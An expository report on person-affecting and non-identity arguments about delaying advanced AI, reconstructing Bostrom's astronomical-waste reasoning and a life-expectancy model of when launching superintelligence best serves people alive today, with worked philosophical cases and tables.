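# Person-affecting and non-identity arguments for delaying advanced AI

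## What a delay is and whom it could affect

Person-affecting and non-identity arguments about delaying advanced AI concern whether there is good reason to build the technology later rather than sooner if morality counts only people who exist, or particular people who will exist. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, and some writers call it, or its most capable forms, superintelligence. The most ambitious moral case for going slowly appeals to the vast number of people who could live in the future but never will if something goes badly wrong. Philosophers who deny that merely possible people matter in that way need another reason to slow down, or must accept that there is none.

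A delay means deliberately postponing the development or deployment of advanced AI, by anywhere from months to decades. A government might ban large training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model), companies might agree on a slower schedule, or one company might hold back a finished model. The length of a delay is the time between the date advanced AI would otherwise have arrived and the date it does arrive. Nobody can observe the first date. Pausing one company's project for weeks can delay advanced AI as a whole by only days.

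### Lengths of delay under discussion in 2026

In July, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not say how long it should last. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed speed limits, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in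 *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the longer period would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by a median of about three and a half to five months, and the 14-day period by a median of about four weeks, both with very wide ranges. Lifland himself thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agree on that scale: Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, recommend holding superintelligence back until 2040, ten years after it would arrive in their scenario if governments did nothing decisive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest, calling for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes their proposed treaty as unlimited in duration but adds that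 they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

### Three bad outcomes

People who want to delay advanced AI fear that rushing it will make some bad outcome more likely. Which outcome they fear matters, because the outcomes differ in who would suffer and in whether anyone would survive.

- **Outcome A** is extinction. Everyone alive at the time dies and nobody comes after them.
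- **Outcome B** is a lasting future of lives worth living that are much worse than they could have been. Entrenched misrule is the standard example. Suppose that a small group controls the machines that do most of the work and most of the policing, and that no later generation can remove it. People might still have enough to eat, friends and some pleasure in life, and be glad on the whole to be alive, while lacking most of what a better-run world would have given them.
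- **Outcome C** is a future of lives not worth living. The same kind of regime could produce it by being cruel enough.

Real forecasts do not always fit just one of these outcomes. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* opens by recalling an earlier prediction by Larsen and his co-authors that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. Extinction is outcome A. A concentration of power could lead to B or C, depending on how the powerful treat everybody else, and it could conceivably turn out well if they were both wise and kind. The forecasters recommend a long delay, and others find their forecast far too gloomy. Even if they are wrong about the odds, the moral question remains as long as haste makes A, B or C at all more likely.

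Some bad outcomes from AI pose no special puzzle about future generations, since most of the victims are already alive. Amodei worries, for example, about serious economic disruption and cyberattacks, which could hurt a great many people and still be over in a decade.

### The impersonal case for delay

On an impersonal view, we rank outcomes by the welfare they contain, no matter who has it, and we include people who exist in only one of them. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) applies this view to the pace of technological development in general. It treats the settlement of space as the main benefit and barely discusses AI, but the same reasoning applies to any technology that could either make such a future possible or prevent it.

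Bostrom begins with what looks like an argument for hurrying. The energy of the stars is going unused, and a civilization able to harness it could support an immense population. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10^13 stars. If a computer built around each star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second, then each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 per second. His more cautious estimate leaves out simulated minds and assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

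Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding technology up, even though the waste caused by delay seems to favor speed by any means available. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that anyone could realistically cause last for years or decades, so starting slightly late wastes almost nothing compared with never starting. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

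He does not spell out the arithmetic behind that figure, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose that the resources last for T years and that humanity gets to use them with probability p. The expected value of the future is then proportional to p × T. A wait of d years that raises the probability by one percentage point changes this to (p + 0.01) × (T − d), which increases the expected value as long as d is smaller than 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01). If T is a billion years, that limit is at least ten million years, and it rises as p falls, reaching nearly twenty million when p is one half. By the same reasoning, a delay of ten years, such as the one from 2030 to 2040, would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by as little as one in a hundred million.

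The argument needs few assumptions. Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worthwhile, which he considers a weak assumption because people commonly think even present lives are. He also assumes that a person's welfare does not count for less because many others are happy or because it comes later, though he thinks both assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. Someone who values friendship, character or art alongside happiness can reach the same conclusion.

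Bostrom defines an "existential risk" as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Outcome B qualifies if the misrule is bad enough and permanent. Outcome C also qualifies, but the calculation understates how bad it is. Bostrom counts only worthwhile lives, so a galaxy of miserable people scores the same as an empty one. An impersonal view that also subtracts suffering would rank C below extinction.

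None of this shows that a given delay would make humanity safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, separates the one-off risk of creating superintelligence, which more research could lower, from risks that accumulate while we wait, such as nuclear war. His rough guess in 2022 was that each year of alignment research would reduce the AI risk by about one percentage point, from a starting level of 50%. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards add only about 0.0001 points a year, so waiting would be much safer if they were the only other risks. Engineered pathogens and other new technologies are a more serious concern. If a year without superintelligence added more than about one point of risk from such sources, McAleese's rule would favour building it sooner. He calls his figures very uncertain, and they shouldn't be relied on, but they illustrate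 that the impersonal argument depends on a delay's net effect on risk. Once that effect is clearly favourable, waiting thirty years is hardly worse on this argument than waiting two.

### The same paper on people who are already here

Bostrom also considers the argument under a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, on which our obligations are primarily to "currently existing persons and to those persons that will come to exist". On this view, extinction is bad because it makes past or ongoing lives worse, not because trillions of people never get to live.

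Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, nobody now alive will survive long enough to enjoy much of what space has to offer. Sudden extinction would then take perhaps 40 years of life, on average, from each of the roughly six billion people living when he wrote. That is a huge disaster, but he places it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk becomes one very important cause among several, and a person should choose between them according to where she can do the most good.

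In the second case, some people alive today live to see the prize, because medicine learns to halt ageing or because technology suddenly accelerates. Bostrom argues that technology forecasters have such a poor record that it would be unwarranted to put the chance of this below, say, 1%, and 1% of an astronomically large benefit may still be astronomical. But one person may not be able to benefit that much. Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of much more modest means. Still, new technology might turn resources into far longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why the value of those must fall off sharply.

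If the value of extra years of life does not fall off, present people have more to lose from extinction than their remaining 40 years, which strengthens the case for safety. They also have more to lose from dying of old age before the technology arrives, which strengthens the case for speed. They would not benefit if humanity reached the stars in three hundred years. Bostrom (2003) argues that when speed and safety conflict, the total utilitarian should always choose safety, while the person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying in an extinction against the risk of dying of old age. He does not say how much weight to give each risk. Safety therefore loses its near-automatic priority on the person-affecting view, but the passage does not make a case for haste.

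### Existing, necessary and contingent people

Bostrom refers to "those persons that will come to exist," but he notes in a footnote that what we do now typically makes no future person better or worse off. Any action with a significant effect on the future, he points out, will very probably also change which sperm fertilizes which egg, so different choices lead to different sets of people. He allows an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs, which may become persons whichever way we choose.

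This report uses three terms for the groups that the footnote distinguishes. *Existing people* are alive now. *Necessary people* will exist whichever option we choose. They include everyone alive today and, to a close approximation, children who have already been conceived. *Contingent people* will exist on some of the options but not on others. For example, a woman born in 2060 in a world that launched advanced AI in 2030 is almost certainly contingent, because if the world had waited until 2040, her parents might never have met or might have had a different child. Calling her contingent doesn't mean that she is unlikely to exist, or that she is any less real than other people in the world where she lives. Whether someone is necessary or contingent depends on the choice being considered. A child whom a couple conceives next spring is necessary with respect to a law that nobody will hear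 of until next summer, but quite possibly contingent with respect to a law that changes the couple's plans this winter.

On a *person-affecting view*, the welfare of possible extra people does not count in the way that the welfare of people who exist, or are certain to exist, does, so we need not create happy people. Bostrom (2026) uses a narrower version that counts only the interests of people who exist now.

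A *life worth living* contains more good than bad for the person who lives it. This standard is low enough that a life can meet it despite great hardship and injustice, and despite falling far short of what it might have been. It separates outcome B from outcome C. Because the definition counts only what is good or bad for the person living the life, a tyrant's happy life is worth living in this sense, however much it harms everyone else.

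Without the impersonal case, support for delay has to come from its effects on particular people, and the ten trillion lives per second no longer count. People alive today still count, but waiting can kill them, just as a failed launch can. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and Bostrom's 2026 paper weighs the two dangers in a model of life expectancy. The people who would live under outcome B would have lives worth living, and most of them would never have existed if we had waited. The difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such a choice is called the non-identity problem.

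## Views on which people count

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Someone who agrees thinks that it is good to cure a sick child, but that nobody has a duty to have a child merely because the child would be happy. In *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves restates the second half of the slogan as the principle that adding a person to the world, while leaving everyone else's welfare unchanged, makes the world neither better nor worse. She explains that the principle is appealing because, if an extra happy person made the world better, we would presumably have some moral reason to create her. Many people cannot believe that we have such a reason, even one so weak that almost anything outweighs it.

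*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (Thornley 2024) defines neutrality about creating happy people in terms of what we may do: when all else is equal, we may create people who would have good lives, but we need not. This avoids a problem with defining neutrality as the view that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without her. On that view, the world would be equally good whether a woman had a decent life, had a wonderful life or never existed, even though the wonderful life is better for her than the decent one and no worse for anyone else. Someone can accept Thornley's definition of neutrality, and be neutral in that sense, while believing that more happy people would make the world better, provided she denies that we must always do what is best.

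Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* also uses a broader definition, on which the moral weight of a person's welfare depends on when they exist or on whether they would exist regardless of what we choose. Every view of this kind treats some people as extra, and philosophers disagree about which people.

### Why people accept such views

Thornley begins with a choice between two donations of $4,500. One will save a child from malaria and give her another 70 good years. The other will raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion, and if humanity survives, a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years will follow. Simply multiplying the chance by the number of lives gives ten expected lives, or 700 years, which is ten times what the first donation provides. Many people will want to reply that the child exists and needs help, whereas nearly everyone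 who would benefit from the second donation does not exist and has no need to be brought into existence.

Two claims support that reply. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and worse only if it is worse for somebody. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would be worse for her, but in a world without her, she is not there to be worse off. Together, the claims imply that creating a happy person does not improve the world unless it is better for someone else. Philosophers who accept the first claim often complain that impersonal theories treat people as mere containers for welfare.

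Most person-affecting views also avoid two hard consequences of total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. A total utilitarian would have to let everyone on Earth go from a wonderful life to a barely tolerable one if this created enough extra people with lives barely worth living. She would have to accept the same sacrifice for a chance of less than one in a million of securing humanity's long-term future.

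The argument for the second claim also applies to miserable lives. If we cannot compare existing with never existing, then a life of unbroken torment is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing. By the first claim, creating that person does not make the world worse. Few people can accept this, so anyone who wants to keep the slogan has to weaken one of the two claims or defend the slogan on other grounds.

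### The asymmetry

The usual fix is *the asymmetry*, the claim that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no matching requirement to create happy ones. Thornley illustrates the need for it with Nikita, who imposes a small burden on existing people to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. She acts wrongly on a symmetric view, which gives no weight to extra people whether their lives are good or bad, but rightly on an asymmetric view, which counts the awful lives in full.

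Someone who accepts the asymmetry still has to explain why the badness of a life can count against creating it when the goodness of a life can't count in favour. Lukas Gloor's *Population Ethics Without Axiology* (2022) draws on an answer by the philosopher Johann Frick, who compares having children to making promises. I ought to keep the promises I make, and I shouldn't make one that I am certain to break. But I have no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. In the same way, a person's interests matter if she exists, but that gives us no reason to create more interests in order to satisfy them.

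The comparison makes the asymmetry look less arbitrary, but it leaves open how to judge a population with both good and bad lives, as any large future generation will have. If bad lives count against creating that generation and good lives can never make up for them, it would be wrong to let humanity continue. Thornley calls views with this implication "very hard". Asymmetric views are much easier to believe if they let good extra lives offset bad ones without ever requiring us to create the good ones.

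### Four people and two options

The example in this table is the report's own. The numbers represent lifetime welfare, and any number above zero means a life worth living.

| Person | Launch now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, alive and old | 60 | 50 |
| Ben, born next month either way | 70 | 85 |
| Cai, who exists only with delay | does not exist | 90 |
| Dee, who exists only with launch | 40 | does not exist |

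Ana does better with an early launch because she may not live long enough to benefit from a late one. Ben has time to wait and does better with a late launch because it is safer. Dee's life is worth living but is much less good than Cai's. Suppose also that we may add up the welfare of the people who count.

*Presentism* counts only people who exist now. If people begin to exist at birth, only Ana counts, and launch wins by 60 to 50. The obvious objection is that Ben will certainly exist, and delay would do him more good than it would do Ana harm, yet a presentist has to ignore him. Worse, if she puts the decision off until Ben is born, the totals are 130 for launch and 135 for delay, so she now favours delay even though nobody's prospects have changed. She could have predicted this change of mind, and it is hard to see why she should act on the earlier verdict.

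*Necessitarianism* counts all necessary people, so it includes Ben from the start and favours delay by 135 to 130. The most damaging objection is that it ignores everyone else, even people whose lives would be terrible. If Cai's life under delay were agony, with welfare of minus 1,000, necessitarianism would still favour delay by five points, because the totals for Ana and Ben would not change. Adding the asymmetry solves that problem, but the group of necessary people can still shrink when we add an option. If we add a third option under which Ben is never born, he stops counting, even if nobody would ever choose it.

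One way to avoid this is comparativism, Thornley's name for comparing options two at a time and counting only the people who exist in both. With only two options it agrees with necessitarianism, so it also favours delay here, by 135 to 130. With three or more, its defenders need a further rule for deciding what we may do based on the pairwise comparisons.

*Actualism* counts everyone who does or will exist in the actual world, however far in the future, and leaves out only those who never exist. But who is actual depends on what we do. Suppose we score non-existence as zero. If we delay, the actual people are Ana, Ben and Cai. Delay gives them a total of 225, while launch would have given them 130, because Cai would not have existed. If we launch, the actual people are Ana, Ben and Dee. Launch gives them a total of 170, while delay would have given them 135, because Dee would not have existed.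 In this case, actualism endorses whichever option we choose.

That is a defect because we want a moral view to help us before we choose. A minister deciding between the two options cannot work out whose welfare to count until she knows what she will decide, and by then she no longer needs advice. She could also defend either decision afterwards as the only right one. Caspar Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, objects that on actualism the moral status of an act can depend on whether anyone performs it. Thornley makes the related point, about the version known as strong actualism, that a requirement that holds only if we comply with it has little force while we are still deciding. Actualism can also imply that whichever option we choose, we should have chosen the other. Suppose Cai's welfare is minus 90 and Dee's is minus 40. If we delay, the actual people score 45 and would have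 scored 130 under launch. If we launch, they score 90 and would have scored 135 under delay.

The result changes if we cannot compare existence with non-existence, as the second of the two founding claims suggests, because we then have no basis for scoring Cai's or Dee's absence as zero. One response is to leave out anyone for whom we cannot compare the options. Only Ana and Ben remain, and actualism favours delay by 135 to 130 whichever option we take. The verdict is stable, but actualism now gives the same answer as necessitarianism, and Cai's agony would again make no difference. Another response is to say that if we cannot compare the two options for Cai or Dee, we cannot compare them at all. This goes too far, because one extra happy person would then prevent us from calling it an improvement to rescue ten billion others from misery.

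Cai and Dee also illustrate the difference between *narrow* and *wide* views. Narrow views compare how the same person fares under each option, so they treat Cai and Dee as two separate people who each exist on only one option. Wide views allow a better-off person to take the place of a different, worse-off one in the comparison. If we match Cai with Dee, delay is better, by 225 to 170. Presentism has no narrow and wide versions, because only people alive now count on that view.

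Thornley describes a choice between creating Healthy, whose welfare would be 100, and creating Unhealthy, a different person whose welfare would be 1. If nobody else is affected, narrow views permit either choice, which strikes many people as plainly wrong. Wide views require us to create Healthy. But if existence cannot benefit people, creating Healthy is not better for anyone than creating Unhealthy. Anyone who accepts this and holds a wide view must therefore reject the claim that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Thornley also argues that variations on the case raise problems for both narrow and wide views.

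A wide view can differ from an impersonal one, although both give 225 for delay and 170 for launch here. Suppose that launch would also lead to the birth of Eli, with welfare of 60. The impersonal total is then higher for launch, at 230 to 225. On a wide view, we can match Cai with Dee or Eli but not both, and we do not count the welfare of the one left over. Delay is still better, by 225 to 170 if we match Cai with Dee and by 225 to 190 if we match her with Eli.

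### How much existing people may lose

Now suppose the case involves only Ana and Cai. Ana would have 60 with launch and 50 with delay, and Cai would exist only with delay, with a life worth 90. May we delay, leaving Ana ten points worse off, so that Cai can have that life?

Thornley distinguishes hard views, on which we may not harm existing people in order to create happy ones, from soft views, on which we may if the new lives are good enough. The distinction matters when the main benefit of a delay is that more generations will exist. On a hard view, we could not impose even a small loss on people alive today for that purpose, whereas on a soft view we could but would have no duty to. On either kind of view, one can still defend delay as a way of protecting the lives of existing people.

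Hard views are difficult to accept when the loss to existing people is tiny. Thornley credits a referee with a case in which everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person endures the small pain of scratching her finger. On a hard view, she must not scratch it, however many wonderful lives would follow, while on a soft view she may scratch or refuse. Thornley sets aside reasons unrelated to welfare, such as the value of humanity's survival in its own right, and people who feel strongly that she ought to scratch may be responding to one of those. But many would surely think that the future lives themselves give her some reason to scratch.

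### Objections to the whole family

The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that creating happy people is good, and Thornley cites this argument as one that person-affecting views cannot answer with their two founding claims. His argument starts with a hundred people at welfare 40. In a second option, those people are all at 41, and so are ten billion new people. This looks better than the first option, since everyone who was already there gains and the new people have good lives. In a third option, the hundred are at 40 and the ten billion are at 100. This looks better than the second, since a hundred people lose one point each while ten billion gain 59 each. If both judgments are right, the third option is better than the first, and the only difference between them is ten billion extra happy people.

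Someone with person-affecting sympathies could deny that the second option beats the first once the third is available, arguing that it treats the newcomers unfairly by giving them 41 when they could have had 100. But they would be as well off as everyone else, and I doubt that is much of an injustice. It seems easier to grant that the extra people make the world better but deny that we have to create them. Francis's argument does not count against that position, because it concerns which outcomes are better rather than what we must do.

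Thornley's fission argument challenges the motivation for these views. Without surgery, Anna will live a life worth 80. Surgeons could instead divide her brain after she has lived a stretch worth 70 and put each half into a copy of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would have all her memories and her character, and each would then live a stretch worth 100. The case raises the question of whether we should treat Lefty and Righty as extra people.

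If we do, a hard view forbids the operation, since Anna gets only 70 instead of 80. But she seems to do better by dividing. Had only one half of her brain survived, she would have carried on as Lefty and enjoyed another 100, and it is hard to see how the other half surviving too could make her worse off. A view that forbids the operation therefore seems to go against the interests of the person it was supposed to protect. Giving Lefty and Righty half weight does not solve the problem in every case. If Anna had 10 before the operation and each of them had 60 afterwards, half weights would give a total of 70, still below 80, and Thornley argues that dividing would be better for her in this case too.

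If we don't treat the people produced by division as extra, their welfare counts in full, and the problems of total utilitarianism return in a new form. In a world of people at the start of wonderful lives, we would be required to divide each person repeatedly if that produced enough lives barely worth living to raise total welfare. A defender could avoid this by refusing to add up welfare, or by denying that we must do what is best. Thornley replies that someone with an impersonal view could avoid the original problems in the same ways.

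The argument is ingenious, but its force depends on how strange we find the fission cases compared with the originals. A sacrifice that benefits my own future selves may seem more acceptable than one that benefits strangers who would otherwise never exist. Thornley disagrees but admits to having no further arguments against one version of this point. A reader who thinks it matters a lot who receives the benefit can reasonably remain unconvinced.

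Listing absurd consequences can't settle the matter either, because every theory in this area has some. Arrhenius (2000) proved in *Future Generations* that no theory of population can satisfy a certain set of conditions, each of which looks modest and appealing. Greaves concludes that choosing a theory seems to come down to choosing which intuition one least minds giving up.

### A personal priority instead of a ranking

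Most of these objections assume that a person-affecting view must rank every possible outcome, including outcomes with different people. Gloor rejects that assumption. He thinks that things matter because of somebody's interests or goals, and that no objective theory of value determines which possible population would be best.

Gloor separates two parts of morality. The minimal part, which he sums up as "don't be a jerk", applies to everyone. The ambitious part is for people who want to devote some of their lives to helping others, and he thinks they can reasonably do so in different ways, just as a sprinter and a marathon runner can both aim to be fit. One person might care mainly about people who exist or are sure to exist, and treat merely possible people with basic decency. Another might want as many happy lives as possible. In his view, the first person isn't making a mistake if she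 has no settled ranking of populations that don't yet exist, because ranking them was never her aim.

Basic decency still limits how people may create new minds. Gloor imagines possible people bringing complaints against those who might create them. They could object to the creation of minds that will regret being born, or of minds whose creators could easily have given them better circumstances but didn't. They could not all agree on what would be best for them, because one might want the greatest chance of existing, even at some risk of a bad life, while another would rather never exist than take that risk.

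This defence suits an individual deciding what to do with her time and money. It is less useful in an argument about whether to delay advanced AI, because she cannot tell someone who cares about the ten billion extra people in Francis's example that he is wrong to do so, only that she has chosen differently. A government has to decide for both of them. Gloor suggests asking existing people how much they care about the long-term future, which would at least give the government some basis for deciding.

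Gloor also admits that he has no satisfying solution to the non-identity problem. Dee cannot complain that we could have given her a better life, because if we had delayed, she would never have existed. He tentatively suggests thinking of newly created people as a group with interests of its own, and asking whether we showed enough concern for that group when we created someone with mediocre prospects instead of someone else with excellent ones.

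## What delay does to the prospects of people alive today

Every person-affecting view gives weight to the interests of people alive today. A reckless launch of advanced AI could kill them, but they could also die of old age while the world waits for a safer one. AI capable of wiping out humanity would probably also be capable of transforming medicine, and it might cure the diseases of old age. Anyone who died during a delay would miss any such cures.

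About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. An advocate of speed can agree that extinction would be a disaster and still think that people alive today should accept the risk if it is not too high. She might say, for example, that delay makes sense if the risk is above 50% and is a mistake if it is below 15%.

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom tries to work out when delaying advanced AI would help people alive today and when it would harm them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She may die in surgery, but she will die of the disease without it, and waiting may or may not bring a better surgeon. Bostrom thinks that counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, but he does not claim that it is right all things considered.

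### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, based on a life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

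If launching kills everyone with probability p, it gives a person a life expectancy of (1 − p) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even at a risk of 50%, life expectancy is 700 years.

One reader objected that by this reasoning we should also accept a deal that kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he did not mean to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The model shows only that, under the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. It does not account for how the benefits are distributed or whether later years of life are worth as much as earlier ones. The reply is fair, but the paper's table of these limits is titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

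The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. The 1,400-year figure also depends on every survivor getting the treatments. If only one in ten got them and the rest lived for another 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%. If only a few thousand billionaires got them, as another reader feared, the average would barely exceed 40 years and almost any risk would be too high.

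The model leaves out the possibility that people alive today survive the launch and then live under lasting misrule. A more general version of the formula, which allows the quality of life to change, can represent milder misrule. If life after the launch were half as good as life today, the limit would still be 94%, because people would live so much longer. But the formula requires the quality of life to be positive, so it cannot represent people trapped in lives not worth living, for whom 1,400 years would be far worse than 40.

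### The best time to launch

People who want a delay rarely want it to last forever. They hope safety research will make a later launch less dangerous, so Bostrom next asks how long it is worth waiting for that.

He assumes that before the launch everyone faces the same yearly death rate, m0 = 1/40, and that after a successful launch the rate is m1 = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls by a constant fraction g each year. If g is 10%, for instance, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. In continuous time, the risk of launching at time t is p0 × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). The life expectancy of someone alive today is then

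E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1.

The first term is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk equals (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r). Solving for the time gives

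t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ],

and if this is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose that the risk is 20% and g is 10%. By waiting another year, a person gets to live that year, and the fall in risk adds roughly 29.5 years to her life expectancy (0.105 × 0.2 × 1,400). But she also has a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch and losing the 1,120 years she could have expected from it, an average loss of 28 years. Waiting is therefore slightly better for her. If the risk is only 5%, she gains about 8 years by waiting and loses about 33, so she should want an immediate launch.

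With g at 10%, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives the following results:

- For p0 = 5%, the expression in square brackets is 0.27. Its logarithm is negative, so there is no wait.
- For p0 = 20%, it is 1.07, and the best wait is about eight months.
- For p0 = 50%, it is 2.68, and the best wait is about 9.4 years.

This table shows how long it is best to wait at other rates of progress. The second column, calculated from the formula, gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

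| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both lead to short waits, but for different reasons. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people who wait are likely to die before the launch becomes much safer, so they may as well accept a risk as high as 69%. If it falls by 90% a year, they should hold out for a risk of 1%, but they will get there in less than two years. The longest waits come in between, and they are longest of all when the initial risk is extreme. At 95%, with progress of 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years. (Bostrom's table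 has 14.3 for this case, an error that a reader pointed out.)

The second column also shows that, with progress of 10% a year, the supposedly best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%. Launching at that level of risk sounds mad to most people. The result follows from treating an early death and a missed chance at 1,400 years of life as the same kind of loss.

In the 20% case, the exact date makes little difference to life expectancy. By the report's calculation, waiting eight months raises it by less than one year out of 1,120. Waiting five years would lower it by about 2.4% from its peak but cut the chance that everyone dies from 20% to 12%. Someone with even a mild further reason to avoid extinction, such as some concern for later generations, could therefore choose a much longer delay while giving up little of her own life expectancy.

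One reader worried that a society using this method would never launch, because each time it repeated the calculation for the people then alive, it might again find that it should wait. This does not follow in the model, because the risk keeps falling towards the level at which launching is best. But Bostrom describes another way postponement might become endless. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they benefit from waiting, and by the time they no longer do, younger people may have replaced them.

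### Who dies while the world waits

Forty years left to live is an average, and the same delay can be good for a young person and very bad for an old one. In this report's own calculation, which again assumes a 20% risk and 10% progress, someone with 60 years left (m0 = 1/60) does best if the world waits about four years. Someone with 10 years left does best with an immediate launch, and would want one at any risk below about 48%.

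Both calculations still overstate the harm of delay because they use a constant yearly chance of dying for each person. If everyone had a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, about 200 million people would die in the first year of a delay. The actual figure is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the world's population. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people die towards the end of their expected remaining years rather than at an even rate from the start.

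The report's own calculation replaces the 2.5% death rate with 1%, which is slightly above today's rate because people alive now will get older during the delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this change lengthens the best wait from eight months to more than eight years, and the risk at launch is about 8% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, there is still no reason to wait.

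For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, the difference is larger still. Her current death rate is already the rate Bostrom assumes for life after a successful launch. She needs superintelligence to stop her ageing eventually, but it would hardly lower her chance of dying next year. In terms of lifespan, she loses almost nothing by waiting until her death rate starts to climb, and a four-year wait is probably much too short for her.

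Better medicine could help people alive today survive a longer delay. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to postpone the launch of superintelligence for 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. People who want a long delay therefore have a strong reason to support research on ageing, including research that uses less capable AI.

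### Impatience, better lives and caution

The calculations so far give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, so each year counts for about 3% less than the one before. By this report's own calculation, the 1,400 years after a launch are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. The risk above which it would be better never to launch falls from 97% to 44%.

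He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, so people lose more by waiting. Finally, he accounts for most people's unwillingness to take a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. He raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a value he bases on research in health economics. Doubling the total then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of survival before taking such a gamble.

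The next table follows the 10% rate of progress through these changes. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Best wait at 20% risk | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
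| Caution about large gambles | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years can lengthen the best wait before launch, as can caution, while the prospect of a better life afterwards shortens it. None of these factors changes the overall picture at this rate of progress, but some do when progress is slow. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best for people who value every year equally, but waiting 29 years is best for people with a 3% discount rate. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

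The prospect of a better life after the launch gives a person only a limited reason to want an earlier launch, because she has to survive it to enjoy that life. With a discount rate of 3%, progress of 10% and an initial risk of 50%, she would still do best to wait more than three and a half years, even if success made her quality of life a million times higher.

In the version with all three changes, AI is still launched at a risk of about 18% to 22% if progress is 10% a year and the initial risk is 20% or more. Bostrom says even substantial caution has a modest effect, but the caution he assumes is mild. In the first model without discounting, it would lower the highest risk worth taking only from 97% to about 93%. Many people would refuse a bet with those odds no matter how many centuries they stood to gain, and they would not necessarily be confused about their own interests.

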